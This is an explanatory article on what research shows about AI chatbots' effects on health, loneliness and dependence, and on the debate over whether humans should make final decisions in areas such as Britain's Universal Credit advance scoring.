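# The health and well-being effects of AI, and whether people should make the final decisions

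## The health effects of AI and who makes the final decision

Artificial intelligence (AI) can affect people's physical and mental health, both through their use of AI systems and through decisions made with the help of those systems. Researchers have measured only some of these effects. There is also a political dispute over whether a person should always make the final decision when an AI system is used to help decide something serious, such as a diagnosis, a dismissal or a claim for benefits.

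Two invented people, in situations that are not unusual, illustrate the issue. The first is a woman who lives alone and talks to a chatbot every night before bed. She describes her day, asks about a pain in her shoulder, and would be unhappy to lose the conversations. Nobody decides anything about her. Any good or harm the chatbot does her comes from what she reads, how she feels afterwards and what she no longer does with her evenings.

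The other is a man of 52 in Britain who has lost his job and applied for Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. He cannot pay his bills until the first payment arrives, so he asks for an advance. Software scores his request for the risk of fraud before any money is paid. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) describes the tool in its official record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, as a supervised machine-learning classifier, a program that has learned from labelled past cases to sort new ones. The man may never have used an AI system, but a refusal, a delay, or a request for documents that he cannot find can hurt him.

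The woman is exposed to AI by using an app, which she can close. The man is exposed through a decision about him that was made partly by AI. He cannot choose another benefits office and may not know that a score exists. Better design or a warning might help her, but he needs a correct decision and a way to challenge a wrong one.

### The applications and how many people use them

Most people encounter AI through general-purpose chatbots, which are conversational systems built for any task, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users in late September. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in August that Gemini had passed one billion monthly users, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google's Gemini AI assistant reaches one billion users*. These are the companies' own counts, and they can't be added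 together because many people use both products.

Surveys give a rougher but more independent picture. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier (TechSpot, *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society*, June 2026). In *Human Purpose in Peril*, an Elon University survey by Rainie and Anderson (2026), 65% of US adults said they had used a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, in the past week. Weekly use should be lower than overall use, so the gap probably comes from wording or sampling. *Health and wellbeing in the age of artificial intelligence*, a briefing for the European Parliament by Amand-Eeckhout, reports that 32.7% of people aged 16 to 74 in the European Union used generative AI in 2025, as did 63.8% of those aged 16 to 24. It adds that no specific data exist on how many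 Europeans use chatbots for health questions.

A companion chatbot is one that a company designed as a friend or partner, or that a person mainly uses as one. The definition includes use because much companionship happens on general-purpose systems. *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (Elon University, 2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. A third of that group, or about one adult internet user in eleven, consider the chatbot a friend. AI companionship looks more common among young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) described a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% of whom had used AI as a companion.

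Clinical AI tools differ in that the person who operates them is usually not the person whose health is at stake. The tools help doctors read scans and tissue samples, predict who will fall ill, and choose treatments. Amand-Eeckhout lists radiology, pathology, cancer care and cardiology among the fields already using them. The same tool can affect both a radiologist, who may gain or lose skill by using it, and a patient, who is subject to the decision.

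The same holds for benefit and risk scoring, where a caseworker sees the output and the result affects the claimant. DWP has used its advances model since May 2022. In its fairness assessment of the model, the department reported paying 1.4 million advances to new claimants in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, or roughly £570 each. The National Audit Office counted one machine-learning model in use at the department and four more in development and testing (*Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error*, 2025). By November 2026 the department was testing a model that picks existing Universal Credit claims for review (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, 2026).

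At work, the equivalent is algorithmic management, in which software assigns, monitors, rates, pays or dismisses workers. Examples include a delivery rider whose app assigns jobs and a warehouse picker whose scanner records every pause.

Journalists use AI to draft, translate and summarise, and online platforms use it to rank posts and remove those that break their rules. Readers sometimes see the results without looking for them. Southern (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*, reported that 60% of US adults read AI Overviews, the summaries in Google's search results. People who read these summaries are using AI, while those whose posts a platform deletes, or whom an automated article wrongly accuses, are affected by a decision.

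### Health, well-being and how researchers study them

Health is the condition of a person's body and mind, including any illness and how far it limits them. Well-being is the broader matter of how a person's life goes for them, which researchers measure by mood, life satisfaction, loneliness and daily functioning. Either can be good while the other is poor. A man with diabetes, for example, may be content with his life. Official definitions often combine the two. The European Commission, in the policy that Amand-Eeckhout cites, counts physical health, mental health and social life as parts of well-being.

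Researchers use two main designs to learn whether an application changes any of this. In a randomised trial, they assign people to conditions by chance. For example, they might toss a coin for each of a thousand volunteers, give a nightly chatbot to those who get heads, and measure everyone's loneliness after a month. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, so researchers can attribute a difference larger than chance would produce to the chatbot. In an observational study, researchers record what people choose to do. This is cheaper and can cover millions of people over years, but it is hard to separate the effects of an application from differences between the people who choose to use it and those who don't. In the Gallup study, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. The chatbot may have made them lonely, lonely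 people may have sought out a chatbot, or something else, such as a move to a new town, may have caused both.

Opinion polls do not establish whether chatbots are good for people's health, even when the people polled use them. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that nearly everyone who asks chatbots about health considers the information helpful. But an audit cited by Amand-Eeckhout put everyday medical questions to five popular chatbots and found about half of the answers problematic. Both findings can be true, since a person may feel helped by a wrong answer. Responses were more negative when Pew measured worry about other people's use. According to Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, more of the 3,488 adults surveyed thought chatbots hurt those who turn to them for social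 and mental health support than thought they help. Linthicum (2026), in *AI Companions*, a Stanford report, describes companion chatbots as advancing faster than the research on them.

Another problem with research on people subject to decisions is that the organisation running the system tends to measure the results it wants. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports that the British benefits department compared its advances model with a randomly chosen sample of requests and found the model about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk. Random selection serves the same purpose here as in a medical trial. But the outcome measured was fraud found, so the comparison cannot show how a week's delay affected an honest claimant's sleep or rent. The department's fairness assessment does at least consider how promptly flagged claimants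 receive their money.

### The argument for human final decisions

In a human final decision, nothing takes effect until a person with the authority to decide otherwise has decided. The opposite is an automated decision, which has real consequences for someone and takes effect without a person judging the case. There are many degrees of human involvement between the two.

People who want humans to keep the last word do not all reason alike, but a common version of the case has four steps:

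1. AI applications affect health and well-being in ways not yet known.
2. Decisions that can seriously harm people should rest with someone able to notice errors, answer for them and hear the person affected.
3. Only humans meet that description.
4. So final decisions in high-stakes fields should rest with humans by rule.

Step 1 is a claim about evidence, and better studies could make it false. Step 2 is a moral claim. Someone who accepts it would object even to a machine that made very few mistakes if nobody could answer for them. Step 3 is a claim about abilities. It can be challenged because machines may come to do some of what it reserves for people, and because people may fail to do it. For example, a caseworker with a long queue and no time for each file may notice few errors and listen to nobody.

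Steps 2 and 3 together already suggest that humans should decide, whatever the state of the research. Step 1 seems to add a reason for caution, and so for a fixed rule instead of separate judgements for each field. Yet much of the uncertainty in step 1 concerns the woman with the chatbot, whose situation involves no final decision, whereas the rule in step 4 would protect the man with the benefit claim. Extending the argument from her situation to his would require either evidence about systems that score and sort people, or a separate reason why ignorance about the effects of chatbots justifies caution about those systems.

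Whether a person makes the final decision in the man's case depends on what counts as the decision. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records a government minister telling the House of Commons in October 2026 that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". A member of staff makes each refusal. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes the department's most senior official as saying that staff rejected around 7,000 requests over three years that the model had identified as high-risk. If the other years resembled 2024–25, that is one refusal for about every 600 advances paid. Formally, then, a person would make the final decision to refuse the man's request. But the department's own analysis, which the National Audit Office summarised, showed that the model over-referred non-UK nationals and claimants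 aged 45 and over, and that these groups were more likely to face requests for further evidence. The man is 52, so he belongs to one of these groups, and a flag from the model could burden him with extra checks even if a caseworker then approved his request.

People often use the same slogan for the broader demand that humanity keep control of AI as a whole. Constantin (2026), in *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack*, reported that the British prime minister told members of parliament "we're at the tipping point" and cited an official warning that AI could advance faster than humans can control it. A country could have a caseworker make every decision to refuse a benefit and still lose control of AI in Burnham's sense.

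### Who holds the view and who doubts it

Many supporters ask for something weaker than step 4. Britain's Trades Union Congress, a union federation, has proposed a legal right to human review of high-risk decisions at work, which would let workers contest a decision after software has made it. Journalists' organisations tend to go further. Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group, and its partners launched the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism in 2023. The charter keeps human judgement central to editorial choices and holds publishers responsible for what they publish. Some patient groups want a clinician to make the final decision on every diagnosis and course of treatment. European law requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and Amand-Eeckhout concludes that the health benefits of AI depend on that oversight.

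Disabled people's organisations in Britain have challenged benefit scoring over its secrecy and its apparent targeting of people on disability benefits, rather than over a lack of human involvement. The legal campaign group Foxglove investigated the Department for Work and Pensions' fraud algorithm with the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports that the system gives each claimant a risk score and that human agents then review the cases. A public watchdog, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), later examined possible discrimination by nationality in the scoring of advances. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that the IMA took no further action.

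The doubters disagree with different steps of the argument. The economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, with the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and others, used records of American bail hearings to argue that a statistical prediction can be better than a judge's, which bears on whether people notice errors better than machines do. The legal scholar Aziz Huq has argued against a general right to a human decision and prefers a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, shares many of the supporters' worries about automated decisions but doubts their remedy. He thinks people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that such rules require, and that a nominal human check can make it easier for an agency to adopt a system it should have rejected.

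## What is unknown about health effects, and why

The argument that people should make the final decisions starts from the claim that AI affects health and well-being in ways not yet known. Researchers may not know how often a harm occurs, whether AI use causes the harm or the harm leads to AI use, what the long-term effects are, or whether a result for one model holds for its successor. A study can answer one of these questions without answering the others.

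Estimates of how often people become emotionally dependent on chatbots can differ by a factor of about 500. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 users in which 76% scored as lightly to moderately dependent. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Both figures could be accurate, because the survey used a questionnaire and included mild cases, while OpenAI counted people whose conversations showed signs of attachment in a single week. Diel and colleagues also warn that some questionnaires mix emotional with practical reliance. Someone who can no longer write an email without a chatbot might score as dependent without feeling anything for it.

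Even when researchers find a clear association, they may not know what caused what. One study in the same review assessed 3,843 adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. This suggests that unhappy teenagers seek out chatbots, though two measurements could miss a harm that builds slowly. *Beyond Frequency* found no association between how often the Chinese university students it surveyed used generative AI and their depressive symptoms. However, students who used it to search for information had slightly fewer symptoms, and those who used it for company had slightly more. As with loneliness in the Gallup study, the symptoms may have come first.

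The long-term effects are unknown mainly because too little time has passed. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so nobody has yet followed a child from a first conversation with it at age ten to adulthood. Experiments have found that people who hand mental work to chatbots do worse on later tasks, but Diel and colleagues found no research on the long-term effects.

Models also change faster than researchers can study them. On OpenAI's own test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, one version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 27% of the time, and the version that replaced it in 2025 did so 92% of the time. A study of people who used the earlier version might therefore reveal little about the later one. The improvement may be smaller in ordinary use, and Diel and colleagues cite early independent analyses that found risks in the updated model.

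### What researchers have studied

Diel and colleagues tried to map all the research on how chatbots might harm mental health. They searched five databases in September 2025, ran a second search in November, and narrowed 3,137 records to 119 studies, which they sorted into five groups.

| Group | Studies | Main designs |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual papers | 32 | Essays, editorials and narrative reviews, with no new data |
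| Use for mental health support | 29 | 18 tests of chatbots' answers, 5 interview studies, 4 reviews, 2 studies of patients' conversations with chatbots |
| Overreliance on chatbots for mental work | 15 | 5 correlational studies, 4 interview studies, 3 experiments, 3 reviews |
| Dependence | 36 | 19 correlational studies at one point in time, 6 interview studies, 4 analyses of online forums, 1 study over time, 1 experiment |
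| "AI psychosis" (delusions linked to chatbot use) | 7 | 6 conceptual papers, 1 test of chatbots' answers |

The conceptual papers named 22 kinds of harm. Thirteen papers mentioned data security and privacy, twelve false information, twelve bias, and nine sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. These counts reflect how much authors worry about a harm, which may have little to do with how often it happens. Only one conceptual paper mentioned that a service might suddenly shut down, but in another study, researchers interviewed 58 people who had lost a companion chatbot this way, and some compared the loss to the death of a loved one.

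Most studies in the group on mental health support used vignettes. A researcher writes a message from an imaginary person in distress, sends it to a chatbot, and asks clinicians to judge the reply. This method can show that a chatbot can give a dangerous answer, but not whether a real person would have believed the answer, ignored it or closed the app. Diel and colleagues conclude that the causal link between harmful replies and users' mental health "remains unresearched". They found no research on whether sycophancy makes users' symptoms worse.

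Vignettes also usually start with an empty chat, whereas a real user may have months of history with the same system. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. A clinician who grades one reply at a time could approve every reply in such a conversation and miss the drift.

Randomised trials would be better at identifying causes, but it would be unethical to assign suicidal people to a chatbot that researchers expect to harm them. Diel and colleagues write that they found no randomised trials, although elsewhere they describe one on dependence with 981 participants. Outcomes in that trial did not differ significantly between the assigned conditions. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the trial does not show whether heavier use was the cause.

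By design, the review excluded studies that focused on benefits, and it did not grade the quality of the studies it included. It cautions against reading its findings as evidence that chatbots do more harm than good. It also excluded physical health and every kind of AI other than chatbots based on language models, so none of its 119 studies covers people whose welfare claims are scored by software.

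### Unsafe answers and harmed patients

Research on medical advice has a similar gap between what a chatbot writes and what happens to the person who reads it. In one of the more careful studies, *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) collected 222 questions that people commonly type into search engines, such as "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?" They put each question to four chatbots through the public websites, and physicians graded the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one.

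An answer was problematic if it was worse than what a board-certified physician would write, and unsafe if acting on any part of it could harm the patient.

| Chatbot | Problematic answers | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48 (21.6%) | 5.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61 (27.5%) | between 5.0% and 13.1% |
| GPT-4o | 70 (31.5%) | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.0 and 3.1 | 96 (43.2%) | 13.1% |

Some of these differences could be due to chance. Claude and Gemini each gave significantly fewer problematic answers than Llama, but the difference between Claude and GPT-4o was not statistically significant. Claude also gave significantly fewer unsafe answers than both GPT-4o and Llama.

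The most common fault was not asking questions first. When asked about a child who had swallowed a penny, GPT-4o did not check whether it might have been a button battery, which needs emergency removal. Several chatbots suggested giving infants water, which can kill a young baby.

But the advice about water harms a baby only if the baby is young enough, the parent follows the advice, and the baby drinks enough to fall ill. If 5% of answers are unsafe, a quarter of those reach someone the error could endanger, a fifth of these people act on it, and a tenth of those who act come to harm, then 25 of every 100,000 people who ask are harmed. If the last three shares are each a half instead, 625 are harmed. These shares are invented. Nobody has measured the real ones, and plausible guesses give results that differ by a factor of 25.

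Draelos and colleagues point out that if Americans send chatbots 43 million medical questions a month, a 5% rate means more than two million unsafe answers a month. This assumes that people's real questions resemble the 222 in the study. To estimate the extra harm, researchers would also have to know what people would have done without a chatbot. Some would have seen a doctor, and others would have followed worse advice from a website. Draelos and colleagues believe doctors give unsafe answers far less than 5% of the time, since they know the patient and can see the medical record, but acknowledge that the rate is unknown. They also collected anecdotes of good and bad advice. ChatGPT reportedly sent one man to hospital in time to save his life, and falsely reassured another who was having a transient ischaemic attack, often called a mini-stroke.

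The grades are uncertain because only one physician judged each answer, and clinicians often disagree about safety. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a study in Nigeria, clinicians' agreement on safety was between 0.44 and 0.50, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed less about safety than about the other qualities they rated.

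Results also depend on which questions researchers ask. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes an audit that found about half of the answers from five chatbots problematic. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* (2026) covered nerve pain caused by diabetes and found 28 of 300 answers unsafe or potentially unsafe. The researchers classed six of those as major. The difference between such studies is not evidence of a trend, because their questions and grading methods differed.

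Draelos and colleagues collected nearly all the chatbots' answers between September and December 2024, and the developers updated the chatbots while the physicians were still grading. Meta replaced its model while the answers were being collected, so 15 of the Llama answers came from the old version and 207 from the new one.

### OpenAI's estimate of suicidal planning

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Only the company could have produced this estimate. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025), so the estimate corresponds to about 1.2 million people a week.

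This is a very large number of people in danger, and a good reason to make sure ChatGPT responds well to them. But the number cannot show whether ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, prevented a suicide or had no effect. To find out, researchers need to know how many of the same people would have been planning suicide that week if they had never used a chatbot.

OpenAI's figure is compatible with ChatGPT causing crises, preventing them, or having no overall effect. If the comparison rate were also 0.15%, ChatGPT would have no overall effect, and the 1.2 million would be people who brought an existing crisis to it. If the rate were 0.10%, ChatGPT would be adding 400,000 people a week to the number in crisis. If it were 0.20%, ChatGPT would be keeping 400,000 people a week from reaching that point.

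Surveys of the general population don't supply the missing rate. *Childhood exposure to interpersonal and animal-directed violence* cites a US national survey in which about 5% of respondents reported serious suicidal thoughts in the previous year. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% is weekly, so the yearly share depends on how many of the same users are counted each week. If the same users show signs of planning or intent every week, the yearly share is still 0.15%. If they are different people each week, it is 52 times as high, or 7.8%. The survey figure lies between the two, so ChatGPT's users could be either more or less troubled than the American public. The survey also asked about thoughts rather than planning or intent, and many of ChatGPT's users live outside the United States.

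The 0.15% is an initial estimate. OpenAI warns that its figures may change materially as its methods improve, and that catching enough real cases means accepting some false alarms. When events are rare, false alarms can make up a large share of the cases flagged. If 1,000 users in a million were really at risk, and the system correctly cleared 99.9% of the rest, it would still flag 999 people by mistake. The system could also miss people at risk, since some hide what they intend.

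The company also estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users, or some 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Its estimates for different problems can't be added to get the total number of people affected, because the groups overlap.

### Data that only companies hold

Nobody outside OpenAI can check these estimates, because the conversations and the system that classifies them are private. The company can see how a person's use changed over months, what the person wrote before and after a crisis, and which version of the model replied. Outside researchers usually have to rely on what users remember or on conversations users agree to share.

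Some real conversations are public. Agrawal and colleagues at Duke University released HealthChat-11K, a set of 11,000 health conversations containing about 25,000 user messages, which the Duke University School of Medicine says other researchers can explore. The questions were very different from the exam questions developers often use to test models. According to Duke Today's *The Hidden Risks of Asking AI for Health Advice* (2026), people ask emotional, leading or risky questions, and an answer can be technically correct but unsafe because it misses the medical context. Such data can make tests more realistic, but a transcript rarely shows what the person did next or whether they recovered.

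Companies generally lack that information as well. Hospitals know who was admitted and with what diagnosis, but seldom know what the patient had been discussing with a chatbot. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026) searched the health records of one large American provider for cases in which a chatbot had worsened psychosis, and found a prevalence of 0.013%. The paper describes this as consistent with OpenAI's 0.07%. The comparison is weak, because the study could count only patients with a recorded diagnosis of psychosis, while OpenAI counted anyone whose messages in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The paper calls for studies that include chat logs. Linking logs to medical records, with patients' consent, would let researchers see whether the chatbot use or the symptoms came first, though they would still need to compare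 these patients with similar people who did not use a chatbot.

### What experts want to find out

Several expert groups proposed research agendas in 2026. In January, more than 30 specialists met at an online workshop that the Delft University of Technology organised with support from the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026), published in March, lists the specialists' three recommendations. The first is that governments, health systems and industry should treat the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern, including the use of products not designed for mental health. The second is that those who assess and monitor AI should measure its short- and long-term effects on mental health. The third is that developers of tools for mental health support should design them with clinicians and people who have experienced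 mental illness. One participant asked for "independent investments to test these effects", which would reduce reliance on companies' own figures.

Linardon, Firth and colleagues (2026), in *Multidisciplinary research priorities for artificial intelligence in mental health*, a position paper in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, set out four priorities:

- **Safety and evidence:** trials that compare AI tools with alternatives, standard safety tests, and regulation that can adapt as the tools change.
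- **Ethics and equity:** transparent reporting, representative data, and a role for patients throughout development.
- **The clinician's role:** the skills clinicians need, and who oversees and answers for the use of AI.
- **Implementation:** ways to fit AI tools into existing health systems and pay for them.

Comparative trials would help most with establishing cause. Standard tests would help with changing models, since developers could repeat them at each release. But they would have the same weakness as the vignettes unless someone had first shown that a better score means healthier users. In *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited*, an editorial on the same subject, Birk, Kochhar and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to go beyond showing that a tool is usable and establish whom it helps and when it harms. The agreement between the two papers is not fully independent, because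 John Torous of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston co-wrote both, as well as the review by Diel and colleagues.

The priority on clinicians is the most relevant to who should make final decisions. Linardon and colleagues treat clinician oversight as something researchers still have to define, and they want trials of new ways for clinicians to work with AI. A rule that a clinician must always have the last word would take effect before anyone knew which of those arrangements protects patients.

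## Loneliness, companionship and emotional dependence

Researchers have tested chatbots' effect on loneliness more directly than most other effects of AI on well-being, because volunteers can talk to a chatbot at little risk. In short experiments, people feel less lonely after a friendly conversation with a chatbot. Trials of two to four weeks have not shown lasting relief, and in the largest of them chatbots made people lonelier.

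Loneliness is feeling cut off from others, whether or not other people are around. A person is emotionally dependent on a chatbot when their reliance on it for comfort is hard for them to reduce and displaces other parts of their life. Heavy use means only spending a lot of time with a chatbot.

Heavy chatbot use, loneliness and emotional dependence can each occur without the other two, as in the case of three imaginary sisters. The eldest is only a heavy user. She translates contracts with a chatbot for six hours a day and forgets about it when she goes home. The middle sister is lonely. She eats dinner with her family every night but feels that none of them knows her, and she has never used a chatbot. The youngest is emotionally dependent. She has good friends and talks to a chatbot for only ten minutes before bed, but she has twice tried and failed to stop, and she no longer takes her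 worries to her husband.

Real users also show these combinations. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) lists an earlier classification of companion chatbot users whose groups include "Fulfilled Dependent" and "Lonely Light". In a study of young people covered by the broadcaster KEYT, loneliness and number of friends barely predicted dependent use of AI, and feeling like a burden to others was a better predictor.

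### How researchers measure dependence

In the main trials, researchers measured loneliness with versions of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, on which people rate how often they lack companionship or feel left out or isolated. Questionnaires on dependence vary more, and many are adapted from older ones about phones or the internet. In *AI Technology panic*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) rewrote five statements from smartphone addiction scales to be about AI, including "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence".

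It is doubtful that symptoms of phone addiction carry over to chatbots. Phone addiction scales often treat heavy use as a warning sign, but *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) cites research on video games in which intense players were better off than lonely people who played casually. The study therefore used one scale for emotional dependence, which covers distress at separation and the feeling of needing the chatbot, and another for excessive or compulsive use. Distress at separation is also hard to interpret. It looks like a symptom when people miss their phones, but people miss their friends too, and Sahandi and Banks regard bonds with AI as valid experiences rather than errors.

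The threshold also affects how many teenagers count as dependent. Huang and colleagues asked teenagers to rate five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree) and counted an average above 2 as dependence. A teenager who disagreed with four statements and agreed with the fifth would average 2.2 and count as dependent. By this standard, 17% were dependent at the first survey and 24% at the second. On the one statement about feeling dependent on AI, the shares were only 10% and 17%.

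### Trials with and without a control group

Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran the 981-person trial in Diel and colleagues' review. They asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions. These combined three modes (text, a neutral voice and a more emotionally engaging voice) with three types of conversation. Some participants could discuss anything, some received a daily personal topic, such as what they were most grateful for, and others received a daily impersonal topic, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

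*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The revised version of the paper reports that the assigned conditions made no significant difference.

In March 2025 they had reported small effects, such as people who used either voice mode ending up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. Those estimates adjusted for how long each person used the chatbot, which is risky because the assigned mode affected that time. Participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Comparing only people who used it for equally long can undo the random assignment, since someone who types for six minutes a day may be unlike someone who speaks for six.

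Participants who chose to talk more had worse outcomes on all four measures, whatever the condition. Daily averages ranged from one to 28 minutes, but the researchers did not assign these times. Suppose a participant's girlfriend leaves him in the second week, and he becomes lonelier and spends more of his evenings with ChatGPT. The researchers adjusted for his loneliness at the start, but that would not account for the later break-up. To find out whether time matters, they would have needed to assign some people to talk for five minutes and others for thirty.

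The trial also had no group without a chatbot; its control group typed to ChatGPT on any topic. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly across the whole sample over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the change of season could explain both declines. The trial can therefore be used to compare ways of using a chatbot, but not to determine whether using one is better than not using one.

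*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared people using a companion chatbot with a control group, with 183 participants in total, and found no significant overall effect on loneliness or relationships. A trial of this size could easily miss a small effect.

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) tested whether a chatbot could relieve loneliness as much as a stranger could. They recruited 296 first-semester students, according to the paper's abstract in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. For two weeks, some students texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, some chatted with a supportive bot called Sam, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

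In UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Talking to the chatbot, Sam, eased loneliness no more than writing in a journal, although students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing. When the study ended, the human pairs were the most likely to continue and the journal writers the least likely.

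Neither the amount of conversation nor a lack of warmth seems to explain the difference. Students in both chat groups sent eight to ten messages a day, according to the news site 404 Media, and Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Li suspects that people also need to give support, and the students did reciprocate more often with a person. A simpler possibility is that some of the benefit came from meeting a potential friend on campus, since the human pairs met in person at the beginning, as Metko mentions in the newsletter BrainPost. Texting a stranger in another city might do less.

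The largest trial, in France, produced a worse result for chatbots. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that 12,365 people took part, half in each group. Although the people who talked to AI found the conversations pleasant on average, they became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the control group. They also ate dinner alone more often and spent less time with friends and family.

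The French researchers' *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026), written before the trial, allowed for either outcome. Conversations might help people sort out their feelings and return to their friends in a better state, or they might encourage brooding and replace human company. The results fit the second possibility, but the researchers did not see the conversations, so they cannot confirm what went wrong.

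The harm found in the French trial might come from having to dwell on one's problems every day rather than from the chatbot, because the control group had no daily task. UBC's study partly addresses this by including a group that wrote in a journal, and its chatbot group did no worse than the journal group. The French trial's effects may also be small. The researchers planned a sample large enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If one standard deviation is two points on a ten-point scale of life satisfaction, the trial could detect a drop of about an eighth of a point, which few people would notice.

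Even so, the trial weakens the claim that the effects of AI on well-being are unknown. Researchers now have a good estimate of the direction of the average effect over four weeks for adults who discuss personal matters with a chatbot every day, as instructed. They know much less about people who use chatbots when they feel like it, or who use them for years.

### Following people for a year

To study longer periods, researchers have mostly observed what people choose to do. The Gallup survey of young people from November 2026, which found more loneliness among those who used AI as a friend, illustrates the difficulty of interpreting such observations. Gault reported that loneliness was also more common among those who often talked online with strangers or online-only friends than among those who talked with family or friends they knew in person. Young people with online-only friends were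 also more likely to use AI for company. AI may therefore be one of several things that young people try when they lack close friends nearby. Almost half of the Australians with an AI friend rated the relationship as high quality, compared with only 12% of those in Poland. Gault gave the sample size as 16,000, while *Исследование* (2026), an account in the Russian newspaper Век, gave it as 15,925.

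Gallup surveyed these young people only once. Three studies have surveyed their participants more than once, which makes it possible to see what came first. Huang and colleagues followed Chinese adolescents with an average age of 13. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed American users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters.

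| Study | Participants and timing | Did distress or loneliness predict later AI use? | Did AI use predict a worse state later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 3,843 adolescents, two surveys in 2022 | Yes, anxiety and depression predicted dependence | No |
| Folk and Dunn | 2,149 adults, four surveys over 12 months | Yes | Yes for emotional isolation, no for social connection |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,182 users, of whom 439 answered again about 12 months later | Not tested | Only indirectly, through continued use |

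Huang and colleagues, whose study is also in Diel and colleagues' review, used each teenager's dependence and depression in the spring to predict their dependence in the autumn. Including earlier dependence meant that any link with depression was not just a by-product of dependence that already existed. They also used the same two spring measures to predict depression in the autumn, and repeated both tests with anxiety in place of depression. A lasting problem, such as conflict at home, could still cause both the dependence and the depression or anxiety.

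The technology has also changed a great deal since the first survey, in the spring of 2022. ChatGPT had not yet come out, and the researchers counted voice assistants such as Siri as AI. Children's dependence on smart speakers in 2022 is a poor guide to their dependence on companion chatbots in 2026.

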